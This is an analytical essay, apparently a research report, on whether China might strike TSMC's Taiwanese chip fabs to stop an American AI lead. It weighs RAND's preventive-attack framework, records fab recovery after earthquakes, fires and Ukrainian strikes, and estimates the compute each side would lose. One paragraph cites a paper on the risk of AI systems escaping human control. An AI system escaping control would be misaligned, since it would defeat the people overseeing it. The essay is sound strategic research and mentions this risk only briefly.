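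Most of this is evidence of a fear of losing control of AI, which gives a leader reason to want limits on every country's AI, including his own. Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and these Chinese worries may make such talks easier. To justify a strike on the fabs, Chinese leaders would have to expect the United States to reach a decisive capability first and then keep China from catching up. There is little public sign that they do. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. They viewed the competition as gradual, and thought that applications and freely available "open" models mattered as much as having the most capable system.

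Xi's public position fits that view. At the Shanghai conference he promised to challenge American dominance by releasing open models, according to Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026). An attendee quoted by Fortune (2026) took the speech to mean that China would not let America monopolise AI. But the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. Leaders who agreed with him would see no need to risk a war over an industry they expected to fail anyway.

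China's leaders therefore probably do not hold the belief the argument depends on today, that AGI would bring lasting dominance, but nobody outside the leadership can be sure. A government considering a surprise attack would have good reason to sound relaxed. Mazarr also wrote before Xi's warnings and the *Qiushi* article. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that rapid progress in American labs, continued export controls and talk in Washington of winning the race could change minds in Beijing. American officials who describe AGI as a route to lasting dominance may themselves be persuading China's leaders that it is one.

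### RAND's conditions for a preventive attack

A state makes a preventive attack when it uses force now because it expects to be at a rival's mercy later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), written for RAND, examines whether AGI could lead to such an attack. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in the RAND paper's framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

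They find the danger highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The leaders would also have to think that force could prevent this without starting a general war that left them just as badly off. A separate RAND exercise on American policy offers some evidence that such beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would reward whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures.

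Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, retains this finding. A Chinese strike on the fabs to stop an American lead would be an attack of the second, less likely kind. On this reasoning, Beijing might have more cause to fear an American attack on Chinese AI after the United States had reached AGI.

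Still, the fabs are unusually attractive targets by some of RAND's measures. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had objected to MAIM because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons. TSMC's advanced fabs are in only a few places within range of conventional missiles. But if American forces came to Taiwan's defence, China might suffer almost as much from attacking the fabs as from attacking the United States.

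The dispute over Taiwan matters most for the fourth variable. If Chinese leaders thought a war over the island was coming anyway, they would expect to lose the fabs, and hitting them first might seem to leave China little worse off. AI would then affect when the war started more than whether it did. If they still hoped to absorb Taiwan peacefully, a strike would ruin that hope for an uncertain gain in AI.

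Rapid AI progress would give Beijing the strongest motive to strike the fabs but leave the least time for a chip shortage to matter. Slow progress would give a shortage more time to matter, but it would also weaken the motive by giving China time to catch up. Clark notes that preventive attacks become less likely when AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military. A strike would be both attractive and effective only if Beijing foresees rapid progress several years ahead, or if the final push to AGI requires far more chips than American companies own when it begins.

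An American lead in AI may also never be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that it could not be in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Even if an American AI planned a perfect first strike, the plan could never be tested under real conditions, and China could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, China could lose the AI race badly and still be safe from invasion. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection, so Beijing might still attack because it feared an American capability that could never exist.

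### Reasons for Beijing to hold back

Chinese leaders want Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with chips. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually ruling the island, and destroying the fabs would not bring that any closer. It would kill Taiwanese workers, wreck the island's most important industry and turn the public even further against unification. China would also give up the advantage of surprise. A leadership willing to risk war with the United States would presumably want Taiwan in return, which is a good reason to take a missile strike without an invasion less seriously than an invasion.

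Strategists do consider limited strikes, however. War on the Rocks describes a war game in which participants planned from Beijing's side. One of the three options they debated most was a limited missile barrage followed by a diplomatic ultimatum. They also found that attacking American forces seemed to make little strategic sense for China. But the barrage was meant to coerce Taiwan, and an attacker seeking concessions would do better to spare the fabs at first and threaten to hit them next, because China would lose some of its leverage by destroying them.

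Waiting may also suit China better. Besides Thompson's point that China's relative strength grows each year, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list more immediate reasons for caution, including high youth unemployment, a troubled property market, recent military corruption scandals and troops who lack combat experience. But they also note that the Party Congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and that Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. Xi might see those years as his last chance to settle Taiwan's status himself. That would be a reason to invade even if AI didn't exist, though.

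A strike on TSMC would also invite attacks on China's own fabs. China has far fewer advanced ones, and according to Thompson, SMIC's 7 nm process relies almost completely on Western machines, which export controls would make very hard to replace. If both sides destroyed each other's fabs in Asia, the United States would still have its plants in Arizona and some access to Samsung and Intel, so China could easily end up further behind than it was before the strike.

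In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss at length the risk of machines escaping human control, and also consider preventive war. They doubt that such a war is likely, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that leaders might think differently if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They worry that an AI race would worsen existing tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

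An attack on the fabs during an existing crisis is a more plausible danger than a sudden strike in peacetime, because Beijing wouldn't have to start a war over AI. If a blockade or a naval collision had already brought the two sides close to fighting, fear of American AI might only have to be strong enough to keep Chinese leaders from backing down. Once fighting had begun, adding the fabs to a list of targets would be a much smaller decision than starting a war.

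How China expects the United States to respond matters in either case. Goldstein opposes going to war for TSMC's plants and objects to Taiwanese officials telling Americans that the island is indispensable to them. His advice may be right, but if China expected the United States to follow it, China would have less to fear from striking the fabs. A first attack might then become more likely, even though the risk of a large war would fall.

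### Giving China something to lose

Thompson proposed selling Nvidia's chips to China and opening TSMC to Huawei and others so that China would need Taiwan again. A strike would then cut off China's supply along with America's, and Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear an American monopoly. He also called in Stratechery for much stricter limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, because SMIC might otherwise learn enough to replace TSMC and end that dependence. He admitted that the plan would free China to advance in AI, and that he found some of his proposals distasteful or even dangerous.

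Supporters of export controls, such as Amodei, reply that selling chips to China would give away America's lead. There is good evidence that the controls have slowed China down. Huawei's cloud chief admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, delayed a model because it didn't have enough computing power. If chips are what China lacks most, selling them would give up a known advantage without any way to measure how much restraint China showed in return.

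The two sides disagree about whether a large American lead would be safe. If the United States could build one without provoking an attack, the controls would be worth keeping. Thompson thinks the lead would provoke an attack as long as the chips came from Taiwan. If he is right, the controls become more dangerous the better they work. Their supporters can fairly answer that Chinese leaders don't seem to expect a decisive American lead, so there is little reason to make such a large concession now to reassure them.

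Thompson's plan also assumes that China would let itself become dependent again. Xi has made self-reliance a central aim of AI policy, and Fortune reported that Huawei displayed its own large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Thompson expected that Huawei would still choose TSMC's better chips if it could. It might, but the Chinese government could require companies to keep buying from SMIC as well, or encourage them to stockpile chips. Selling finished chips creates less dependence than manufacturing for Chinese companies does, because delivered chips would keep working after a strike.

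### Why new fabs abroad cut both ways

Building fabs outside Taiwan reduces what an attacker could gain. Mueller calls this approach protecting and preempting, or denial. A state hardens, hides or duplicates its facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. His other two approaches are threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint, such as Thompson's chip sales. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for the same purpose as denial. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and do not propose slowing its rivals. But having many data centres will not protect the American chip supply if nearly all new chips still come from Taiwan.

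New fabs outside Taiwan would eventually make the island a less useful target, but Beijing would learn of them years before they made any chips. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in January 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build, so that year's capital spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Suppose that destroying the Taiwanese fabs today would cut off 90 percent of America's new AI chips, but that doing so in ten years would cut off only 60 percent. A Chinese government already considering a strike would have a reason to carry it out before that share fell.

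The shrinking window of opportunity that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe is closing slowly. Most of TSMC's newest capacity will probably still be in Taiwan when every planned fab in Arizona is finished. Because the company is also building faster in Taiwan, the number of advanced chips that a strike could destroy or keep from being made may keep rising for years. Beijing would lose little by waiting another year, and China's chipmakers could improve in the meantime, leaving it better able to cope after a strike. The window is therefore a weaker reason to strike soon than it sounds, unless Chinese leaders also expect an American breakthrough soon.

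The order in which plants open also affects the risk. An American fab that still sends its chips to Taiwan for packaging gives Beijing reason to think it is running out of time to gain from destroying Taiwan's fabs, but does little to protect American supply. Packaging plants in Arizona would make the existing fab there more useful in a crisis, and may help more in that respect than another fab due in the 2030s. A large stockpile of finished chips would help even sooner, but American companies are already installing nearly every chip they can get.

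## How long a damaged fab or server plant stays out of use

The longer a fab would stay shut, the more China could gain from hitting it. TSMC has recovered from most earthquakes within days. In 2021, a fire that burned a small part of one floor at a Japanese chip plant reduced the plant's output for more than three months. Rebuilding an entire fab would take years. Server plants are easier to replace than fabs, but the chips inside them are hard to replace.

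### Why a fab stops so easily

Chipmaking takes place in clean rooms, where filters keep out nearly all dust, because a speck can be larger than the circuits and ruin them. The machines also need steady power, very pure water and various gases. If any of these fails, production stops, and engineers must check the systems before restarting. Three days after the major earthquake of September 1999, TSMC had its air conditioning and exhaust systems running but expected production to resume only gradually the following week (TSMC 1999). Ordinary trouble on the power grid can also stop work. TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that outages, dips and surges had sometimes interrupted its operations.

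A fab also holds months of unfinished work. If an advanced wafer takes three months to produce, a fab that starts 50,000 a month has about 150,000 in production at any time. A single vibration can destroy entire batches, according to Fortune (2024). If an accident ruined all 150,000 wafers, customers would wait about three months for their next normal delivery, even if every machine was running again the next day. Real accidents have spoiled only some of the wafers, so the gaps in supply have been smaller.

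Machines are the hardest part of a fab to replace. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to some kinds of machine many times, so the line can't easily bypass a missing one. Often only one or two companies make a given kind. They build to order, and their engineers then need weeks or months to install and adjust each machine.

### Stoppages of days or weeks

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from earthquakes, which are common in Taiwan. The table lists the best-documented accidents, with figures mostly from the companies. TSMC's losses for 2024 and 2025 are net of insurance.

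| Plant and date | Cause | Output or money lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Hsinchu, September 1999 | Magnitude 7.6 earthquake and a long power cut | 28,000 wafers; NT$2.8 billion in sales | 80 to 90 percent of normal output after eight or nine days |
| TSMC, Tainan, February 2016 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | About 120,000 wafers delivered late | Deliveries from the worst-hit fab 10 to 50 days late |
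| TSMC, Tainan, January 2019 | Contaminated photoresist | $550 million in sales, postponed | Replacement wafers in the next quarter |
| Renesas, Naka (Japan), March 2021 | Fire | About 17 billion yen for each month of stoppage | 29 days to restart, 97 days to full output |
| TSMC, several sites, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | NT$3 billion | Three days |
| TSMC, mainly Tainan, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | NT$5.3 billion; perhaps 55,000 wafers or more | Two days at the most advanced fab, uncertain at an older one |

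The power cut in 1999 slowed recovery considerably. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC got full power back on the fifth day, when output was still 20 percent of normal, and reached 90 percent on the eighth. TSMC (1999) described a slightly slower recovery, with 90 percent of its equipment ready after a week, but said production would reach only 80 percent by the end of the month. UMC, another Taiwanese contract chipmaker, took 11 days to recover fully, and one of its executives told the Taipei Times (1999) that recovery would have been faster without the outage.

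TSMC has since anchored its machines more firmly and built protection against shaking into its new fabs. The earthquake of April 2024 was the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, but TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that more than 70 percent of TSMC's equipment was working again within ten hours, and all of it by the end of the third day. The fabs kept their power this time. The company told Fortune (2024) that only a small number of machines were damaged, none of them its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. After a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in December 2025, supply-chain sources expected nearly full production within about two days, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025).

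An earthquake's magnitude alone is a poor guide to the damage. The January 2025 earthquake was weaker than the one in 2024 but closer to Tainan. TSMC (2025) put its loss at NT$5.3 billion, or about $160 million, even though no building suffered structural damage. Press estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) suggest that the newest Tainan fab lost at least 25,000 wafers and an older one more than 30,000. The newer fab was fully running two days later, but nobody could yet say when the older one would be fully running again.

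First estimates can also be badly wrong. On the day of the 2016 earthquake, TSMC (2016) expected more than 95 percent of its Tainan equipment to be back to normal in two or three days, with almost no effect on that quarter's shipments. Eleven days later, TSMC (2016) said that one fab would deliver wafers up to 50 days late. TSMC made this error even though it could inspect its own machines in peacetime. Beijing would have to judge the results of a strike from satellite pictures and public statements, and might not know for weeks whether it had stopped the fab for a few days or half a year.

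In 2019 TSMC lost a great deal of output without any damage to its buildings or machines. A supplier had delivered a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that lithography machines use to print patterns on wafers. TSMC noticed only when too many chips failed, and scrapped the affected wafers. TSMC (2019) expected to lose about $550 million in sales that quarter and recover them in the next, once it had made replacements. It later booked a loss of NT$3.4 billion from the incident, somewhat more than it lost to a computer virus that disrupted its machines for three days in August 2018. Customers had to wait mainly because new wafers take so long to make, which repairs could not have sped up.

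### When machines burn

The fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips in cars, did much more lasting harm. It began in one machine at the Naka plant, north-east of Tokyo, early on 19 March 2021, and was out within six hours. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reports that the fire burned about 5 percent of the clean room on the ground floor and 11 machines, about 2 percent of the machines in the building. The upper floor had no fire damage, but the two floors worked as a single line, so Renesas had to stop both.

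Smoke and soot from the fire had contaminated the clean room, and cleaning it took three weeks. As many as 1,600 people a day came from equipment makers, materials suppliers, construction firms and other companies to help, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire. At the end of May it was still at 88 percent of its pre-fire level, and the last replacement machine had arrived a few days earlier, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). Full production returned on 24 June. In *UPDATE 10* (2021), Renesas expected shipments to take about another month to recover, because new wafers still had to pass through the line.

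Renesas could in principle have moved about two-thirds of the affected products to other plants. But the world was short of chips in 2021, and nobody had enough spare capacity to take them all at once. TSMC would have the same problem in late 2026, with every advanced line already full. Its customers would also have to test their designs again before a different fab could make them.

A serious fire would therefore probably disrupt an advanced fab for at least three or four months. Renesas's building was intact and its suppliers worked urgently, but the last of its machines still took ten weeks to arrive. The newest fabs use more complex machines with longer waiting lists. If the fire damaged even one extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the fab might run below full capacity for a year or more, unless TSMC moved one from another site.

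### Strikes on Russian chip plants

Ukraine's repeated attacks on Russian microelectronics plants are the closest wartime parallel. The best-known target is Kremniy El in Bryansk, about 100 kilometres from the border. The plant stopped work after a strike in October 2024 damaged its buildings and power supply. Its director, Oleg Dantsev, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Kremniy El plant ceases operations in Russia* that spare parts for the machines and the power system were difficult to buy.

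Kremniy El had evidently resumed at least some production by 24 January 2025, because it announced another suspension after six drones hit it that night. The Insider's *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack* reports damage to production buildings and a warehouse of finished goods. The first recovery had taken about three months at most, despite Western sanctions. It may have been only partial, and Kremniy El gave no output figures.

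Ukraine attacked the plant again on 10 March 2026 with Storm Shadow cruise missiles. The regional governor said the strike killed six people in Bryansk and injured 42 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike on Russian city*, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry reported damage to production facilities. A Ukrainian partisan group later claimed that production had still not resumed and repairs were under way (Ukrinform, *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*), though the group had a strong incentive to exaggerate the damage. On 7 July the Ukrainian military announced another strike but did not yet know the results, according to the news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026). Ukraine had by then hit the plant at least four times in 21 months, presumably because it thought the earlier strikes had not done enough damage.

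A second plant, in Voronezh, provides less evidence so far. A missile attack there in June 2026 killed at least five people, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). Satellite pictures described by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) show damage to at least two buildings, but they can't show how many machines inside still work.

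Kremniy El employs 1,700 people and makes about $40 million worth of products a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). TSMC took in that much roughly every three and a half hours in early 2025. The Russian plant also makes older and simpler components, which are far easier to produce in a patched-up workshop than 3 nm chips. Its record is decent evidence that a few drones need not close a chip plant permanently, but it doesn't show that TSMC could restart a fab in Tainan three months after a missile strike.

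### What help TSMC could count on

Damaged plants would probably stay out of use longer in wartime than after past accidents, because the companies in those accidents could get all the help they asked for. In 2016 TSMC sent staff from Hsinchu and Taichung to repair the Tainan fabs. TSMC (1999) reported that teams from its main suppliers were in its fabs checking and repairing equipment within a week of the 1999 earthquake. Insurance also paid for part of the damage, but ordinary property policies usually exclude war.

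After a missile strike, foreign engineers might be unable to reach Taiwan, or their governments might order them to leave. Another missile could hit the same building during repairs. TSMC would have little reason to bring in a new machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars until it was fairly sure the attacks were over. If it waited six months, a three-month repair would mean nine months without production.

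TSMC has also spent decades preparing its fabs for earthquakes, and none of the earthquakes in the table brought down a building or did serious structural damage. A missile concentrates its damage and starts fires, so the Renesas fire is probably a better guide than any earthquake, although an attack could start several fires and Renesas had only one.

Access to suppliers could matter more than the physical damage. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, expect that a forced takeover of the island would probably disrupt technology supply chains for years, with an embargo by an American-led group of countries as one possible cause. Under an embargo, even fabs left standing could make very little, because they would soon need foreign parts, chemicals and technicians. This dependence is also why some have suggested that ASML could disable its machines from abroad if China seized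 them. TSMC would be much better off after a limited strike followed by a ceasefire, because its suppliers would want to help.

### Replacing a destroyed fab

Estimates of how long it would take to replace a destroyed fab usually start from the two to three years that C.C. Wei, quoted in Stratechery, gives for building one. That is how long it takes a company that is operating normally, with a trained workforce and suppliers who expected its orders.

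Arizona has been slower. The first fab there took more than three years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production, even with experienced staff from Taiwan. The second will start volume production about two years after the building's completion, if TSMC keeps to its schedule. Some of that gap was a business decision, but the gap suggests that restoring a fab after a strike that gutted it and left its walls standing might still take most of the time needed to build a new one.

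Replacing lithography machines could make the wait longer. In recent years ASML has usually needed 12 to 18 months to deliver an extreme ultraviolet machine, and it sold only 44 of them in 2024. TSMC probably owns well over a hundred. If a strike on several fabs destroyed 50, replacing them would take roughly a year of ASML's output at the 2024 rate, with none left for Samsung, Intel or TSMC's other plants. Waiting times in late 2026 are probably close to 18 months or longer. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC's forecast of its equipment purchases nearly doubled within six months, and lists ASML's machines among the main bottlenecks.

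TSMC's building boom would help it recover somewhat faster. The company could replace destroyed machines with ones meant for its new plants, or prioritize the half-built fab closest to opening. Either might restore some production a year or two sooner than rebuilding on the old site. But it would also use up capacity that customers were already counting on, so for years total supply would stay below what TSMC had planned.

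Nobody has good figures for the loss of staff. Running a 3 nm line takes thousands of engineers and technicians, who learned much of what they know about keeping its yield high by working on that line. Some might die in an attack, and others might join the army or leave Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona fab could draw on the company's workforce in Taiwan, but a company that had lost several of its main fabs might have no such reserve. If one fab were destroyed but most of its staff were alive and willing to return, three to four years from the end of the fighting seems a reasonable guess for resuming production. It could easily take longer if several fabs were destroyed and their staff had scattered.

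An advanced packaging plant would probably take less time to replace than a fab. Like a fab, it needs clean rooms and specialised machines, but it does not need extreme ultraviolet lithography, and TSMC can set up a packaging plant in an existing building. The company bought an old display factory in Tainan in August 2024 and was moving packaging equipment into it within a year. That is still a long time to be without a plant when so many of the world's AI chips pass through only a few of them.

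### Why server plants recover faster

A server plant contains assembly lines, test equipment and many workers. It needs reasonably clean air, but far less clean than the air in a fab's clean room, and most of its machines come from several competing suppliers. If the plant burned down, its owner could send the designs, test procedures and some experienced staff to a plant it owns abroad.

A missile can also damage the building itself. In August 2025, two Russian cruise missiles hit an electronics plant owned by the American company Flex in Mukachevo, western Ukraine. They started a massive fire and wounded at least 19 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Russian Missiles Strike US Electronics Plant in West Ukraine* (2025). President Zelensky said the plant made everyday goods such as coffee machines. Flex is a contract manufacturer that can move such work among its factories in many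 countries, but 3 nm chip production can't be moved that way.

AI server assembly has spread to Mexico and Texas since 2023, which gives some idea of how quickly it can move. In April 2025 Nvidia said it expected mass production to ramp up within 12 to 15 months at a Foxconn plant in Houston and a Wistron plant in Fort Worth. That was an ordinary commercial schedule, and companies might move faster in an emergency. Shifting orders to a plant that already builds the same kind of rack should take weeks or a few months.

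Electricity may be the main limit on how much work another plant could take over from a damaged one. A rack with 72 GPUs draws around 120 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes use on average, and the manufacturer has to run it at full load before shipping it. A plant that tests dozens of racks at once needs a very large power connection and matching cooling, which an empty warehouse with enough floor space may not have.

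The chips inside a burned server plant would often take longer to replace than the assembly line. A hundred racks contain 7,200 GPUs, and making and packaging their replacements would take several months even if TSMC started at once. Other customers have already booked TSMC's capacity. A strike on a server plant could therefore delay one buyer by half a year while hardly reducing the number of servers the industry could assemble.

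How much the plants abroad could help would depend on their supply of parts. Taiwan supplies the processors, many of the boards, and most of the small chips that let operators monitor and restart a server remotely. Power supplies and cooling parts are less of a concern, because the leading Taiwanese makers also have factories in places such as Thailand, Vietnam and China. A plant in Houston could therefore take over from a burned-out one in Taoyuan fairly quickly, but if the fabs were also out of use, it would have to stop once it had used up the chips already delivered.

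## What American and Chinese AI would each lose

A strike on TSMC's fabs would cut off new chips from Taiwan, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. American AI would lose its planned growth, and how much that matters depends on how fast the stock of chips was growing and how long the fabs stayed shut. China would lose fewer AI chips because it gets fewer, but the rest of its economy depends heavily on Taiwanese chips.

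### A year without new chips

Suppose the world's installed AI compute is 100 units and was due to reach 230 in a year. If a strike stopped all new chips, installed compute would still be 100 a year later, minus any chips that had failed, or about 43 percent of the planned level.

Recent growth has been slightly faster than in this example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *Data Insights* series that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. It also found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two figures are consistent, because if sales grow at a steady rate, the installed stock eventually grows at the same rate. If capacity was planned to grow 2.6 times a year and the supply of new chips stopped completely, capacity would be at 38 percent of the planned level after one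 year and 15 percent after two.

Chips already on their way to data centres would soften the loss. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running. At the current growth rate, that delay leaves about 27 units waiting to be installed for every 100 running. The world's compute would therefore keep growing for about three months after a strike. Some of the uninstalled chips might still be in server plants in Taiwan, though, and a wider attack could destroy them.

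Chip failures would slowly reduce the stock. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips or memory interrupted training some 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate. But a restart or repair fixes many such faults, so 5 percent a year is a reasonable guess for permanent losses. Operators short of replacements would also repair chips they now discard.

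Fabs outside Taiwan could supply some new chips. TSMC could make them in Arizona if they could be packaged outside Taiwan, and Samsung and Intel could make them once customers had adapted their designs, which takes a year or more. The last row of the table is based on these sources replacing a tenth of the missing chips, which may be too optimistic for the first year.

| Installed compute as a share of the planned level | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
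|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips at all | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| Adding chips already sold but not yet running | 79% | 49% | 19% |
| Also subtracting failures of 5% a year | 77% | 46% | 17% |
| Also replacing a tenth of the missing chips | 79% | 52% | 25% |

A strike would barely affect an AI project due to finish within three months. A project due in six months would have about three-quarters of the compute it expected, and its lab could probably make up the difference by taking chips from other work. The strike would do much more harm to models planned for the year after that.

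The figures for the second year are less certain, because growth might have slowed even without a strike. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of American GDP, and doubted that it could keep growing so fast unless AI sped up the economy. If the stock would have grown only 1.8 times in the second year without a strike, the shortfall at the end of that year would be smaller, though still large.

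### Making do with the chips already installed

American labs could get more compute without any new chips by taking it from other users. At the end of 2025, the five best-supplied AI developers, all American, used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller AI companies, and the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If Washington had given it half of the AI chips then running in the United States, its compute would have more than tripled. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would have equaled nearly a year of normal growth.

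The government might not need to order chips to be reallocated, because a shortage would raise rental prices and push out users who gained less from the chips. By May 2026, rental prices had already risen by around 30 percent that year. But leading labs have probably taken a larger share of the world's compute since 2025, which leaves less for them to take from other users. Labs also need chips to serve the customers who pay for their research.

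Better algorithms would help too, since they let a lab do more with each chip. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A lab could therefore serve its existing customers with far fewer chips and use the rest for training. But some of that fall in cost came from newer hardware, which a strike would cut off. Training at the frontier has also depended on more compute, with the amount used to train leading language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020.

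Algorithms would have improved even without a strike, so ordinary progress would not bring labs back to their planned level. Suppose better methods would have doubled the work a lab got from each chip over the year. With 46 percent of its planned compute, the lab would have to more than quadruple the work per chip to end the year where it had expected to be. A shortage would give researchers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, but it would leave them fewer chips for the experiments needed to find them.

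AI systems that do research could speed up the search for better algorithms, but they also need chips. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it among these agents, experiments, training and customers. The lab might keep advancing for years on that stock if the agents quickly found large savings, but a lack of compute would hold them back if their ideas needed large experiments to test.

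China's record is another reason to doubt that losing half the planned compute would halve progress. Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones, yet in October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six or seven months behind the best closed models. But Chinese labs can learn from models that American labs release first, while a leading lab has no one ahead of it to learn from in the same way.

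### What China has and where it comes from

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

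Much of China's stock of AI chips consists of Nvidia chips made in TSMC's fabs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold China about 960,000 H20s in 2024. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to comply with American export controls, so together these chips had the computing power of only about 144,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

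China may now buy the stronger H200 as well. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, according to reports cited by TIME. China's legal and smuggled Nvidia chips both depend on production in Taiwan, so a strike there would end those supplies too, unless sellers elsewhere still had stocks and were willing to risk shipping them.

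China would be left with its own production, led by Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google AI processors with more than twice the computing power that Huawei is expected to produce all year.

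Even Huawei's output has relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this fast memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, leaving Huawei dependent on smuggled memory and on Chinese suppliers that are only starting to make it in volume. By the end of 2026, a strike on TSMC would do little direct harm to Huawei's production, because Huawei would already have used most of its TSMC-made processors.

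Huawei's next chips depend on SMIC, which probably can't get beyond a 5 nm-class process before 2030 because of the export controls. Memory is the tighter limit for now. Using only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei could produce around one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce that year. Huawei can also build chips with slower memory, as it has done in 2026, but those chips suit fewer kinds of work.

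Software adds to the difficulty. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If the supply of Nvidia chips stopped, Chinese labs would have to solve such problems faster, and Huawei's software would probably improve as they did so. In the meantime, the Nvidia chips they had already installed would keep running, as would American labs' chips.

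### The cost to the wider economy

Outside AI, China stands to lose more than the United States. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The estimate uses tables of what each industry buys from the others, so it includes effects on companies that never buy chips directly. China is the world's largest exporter of computers, phones and similar goods, as the research firm Rhodium Group notes. A phone factory that cannot get processors also stops buying screens, batteries and cases.

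The best-known economic estimates concern wars and blockades, and none isolates the loss of the fabs. In the most recent large study, published in February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut Chinese GDP by 11 percent in the first year and American GDP by 6.6 percent, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives the study's estimate of the global loss as $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of output. Taiwan would lose 40 percent of its GDP.

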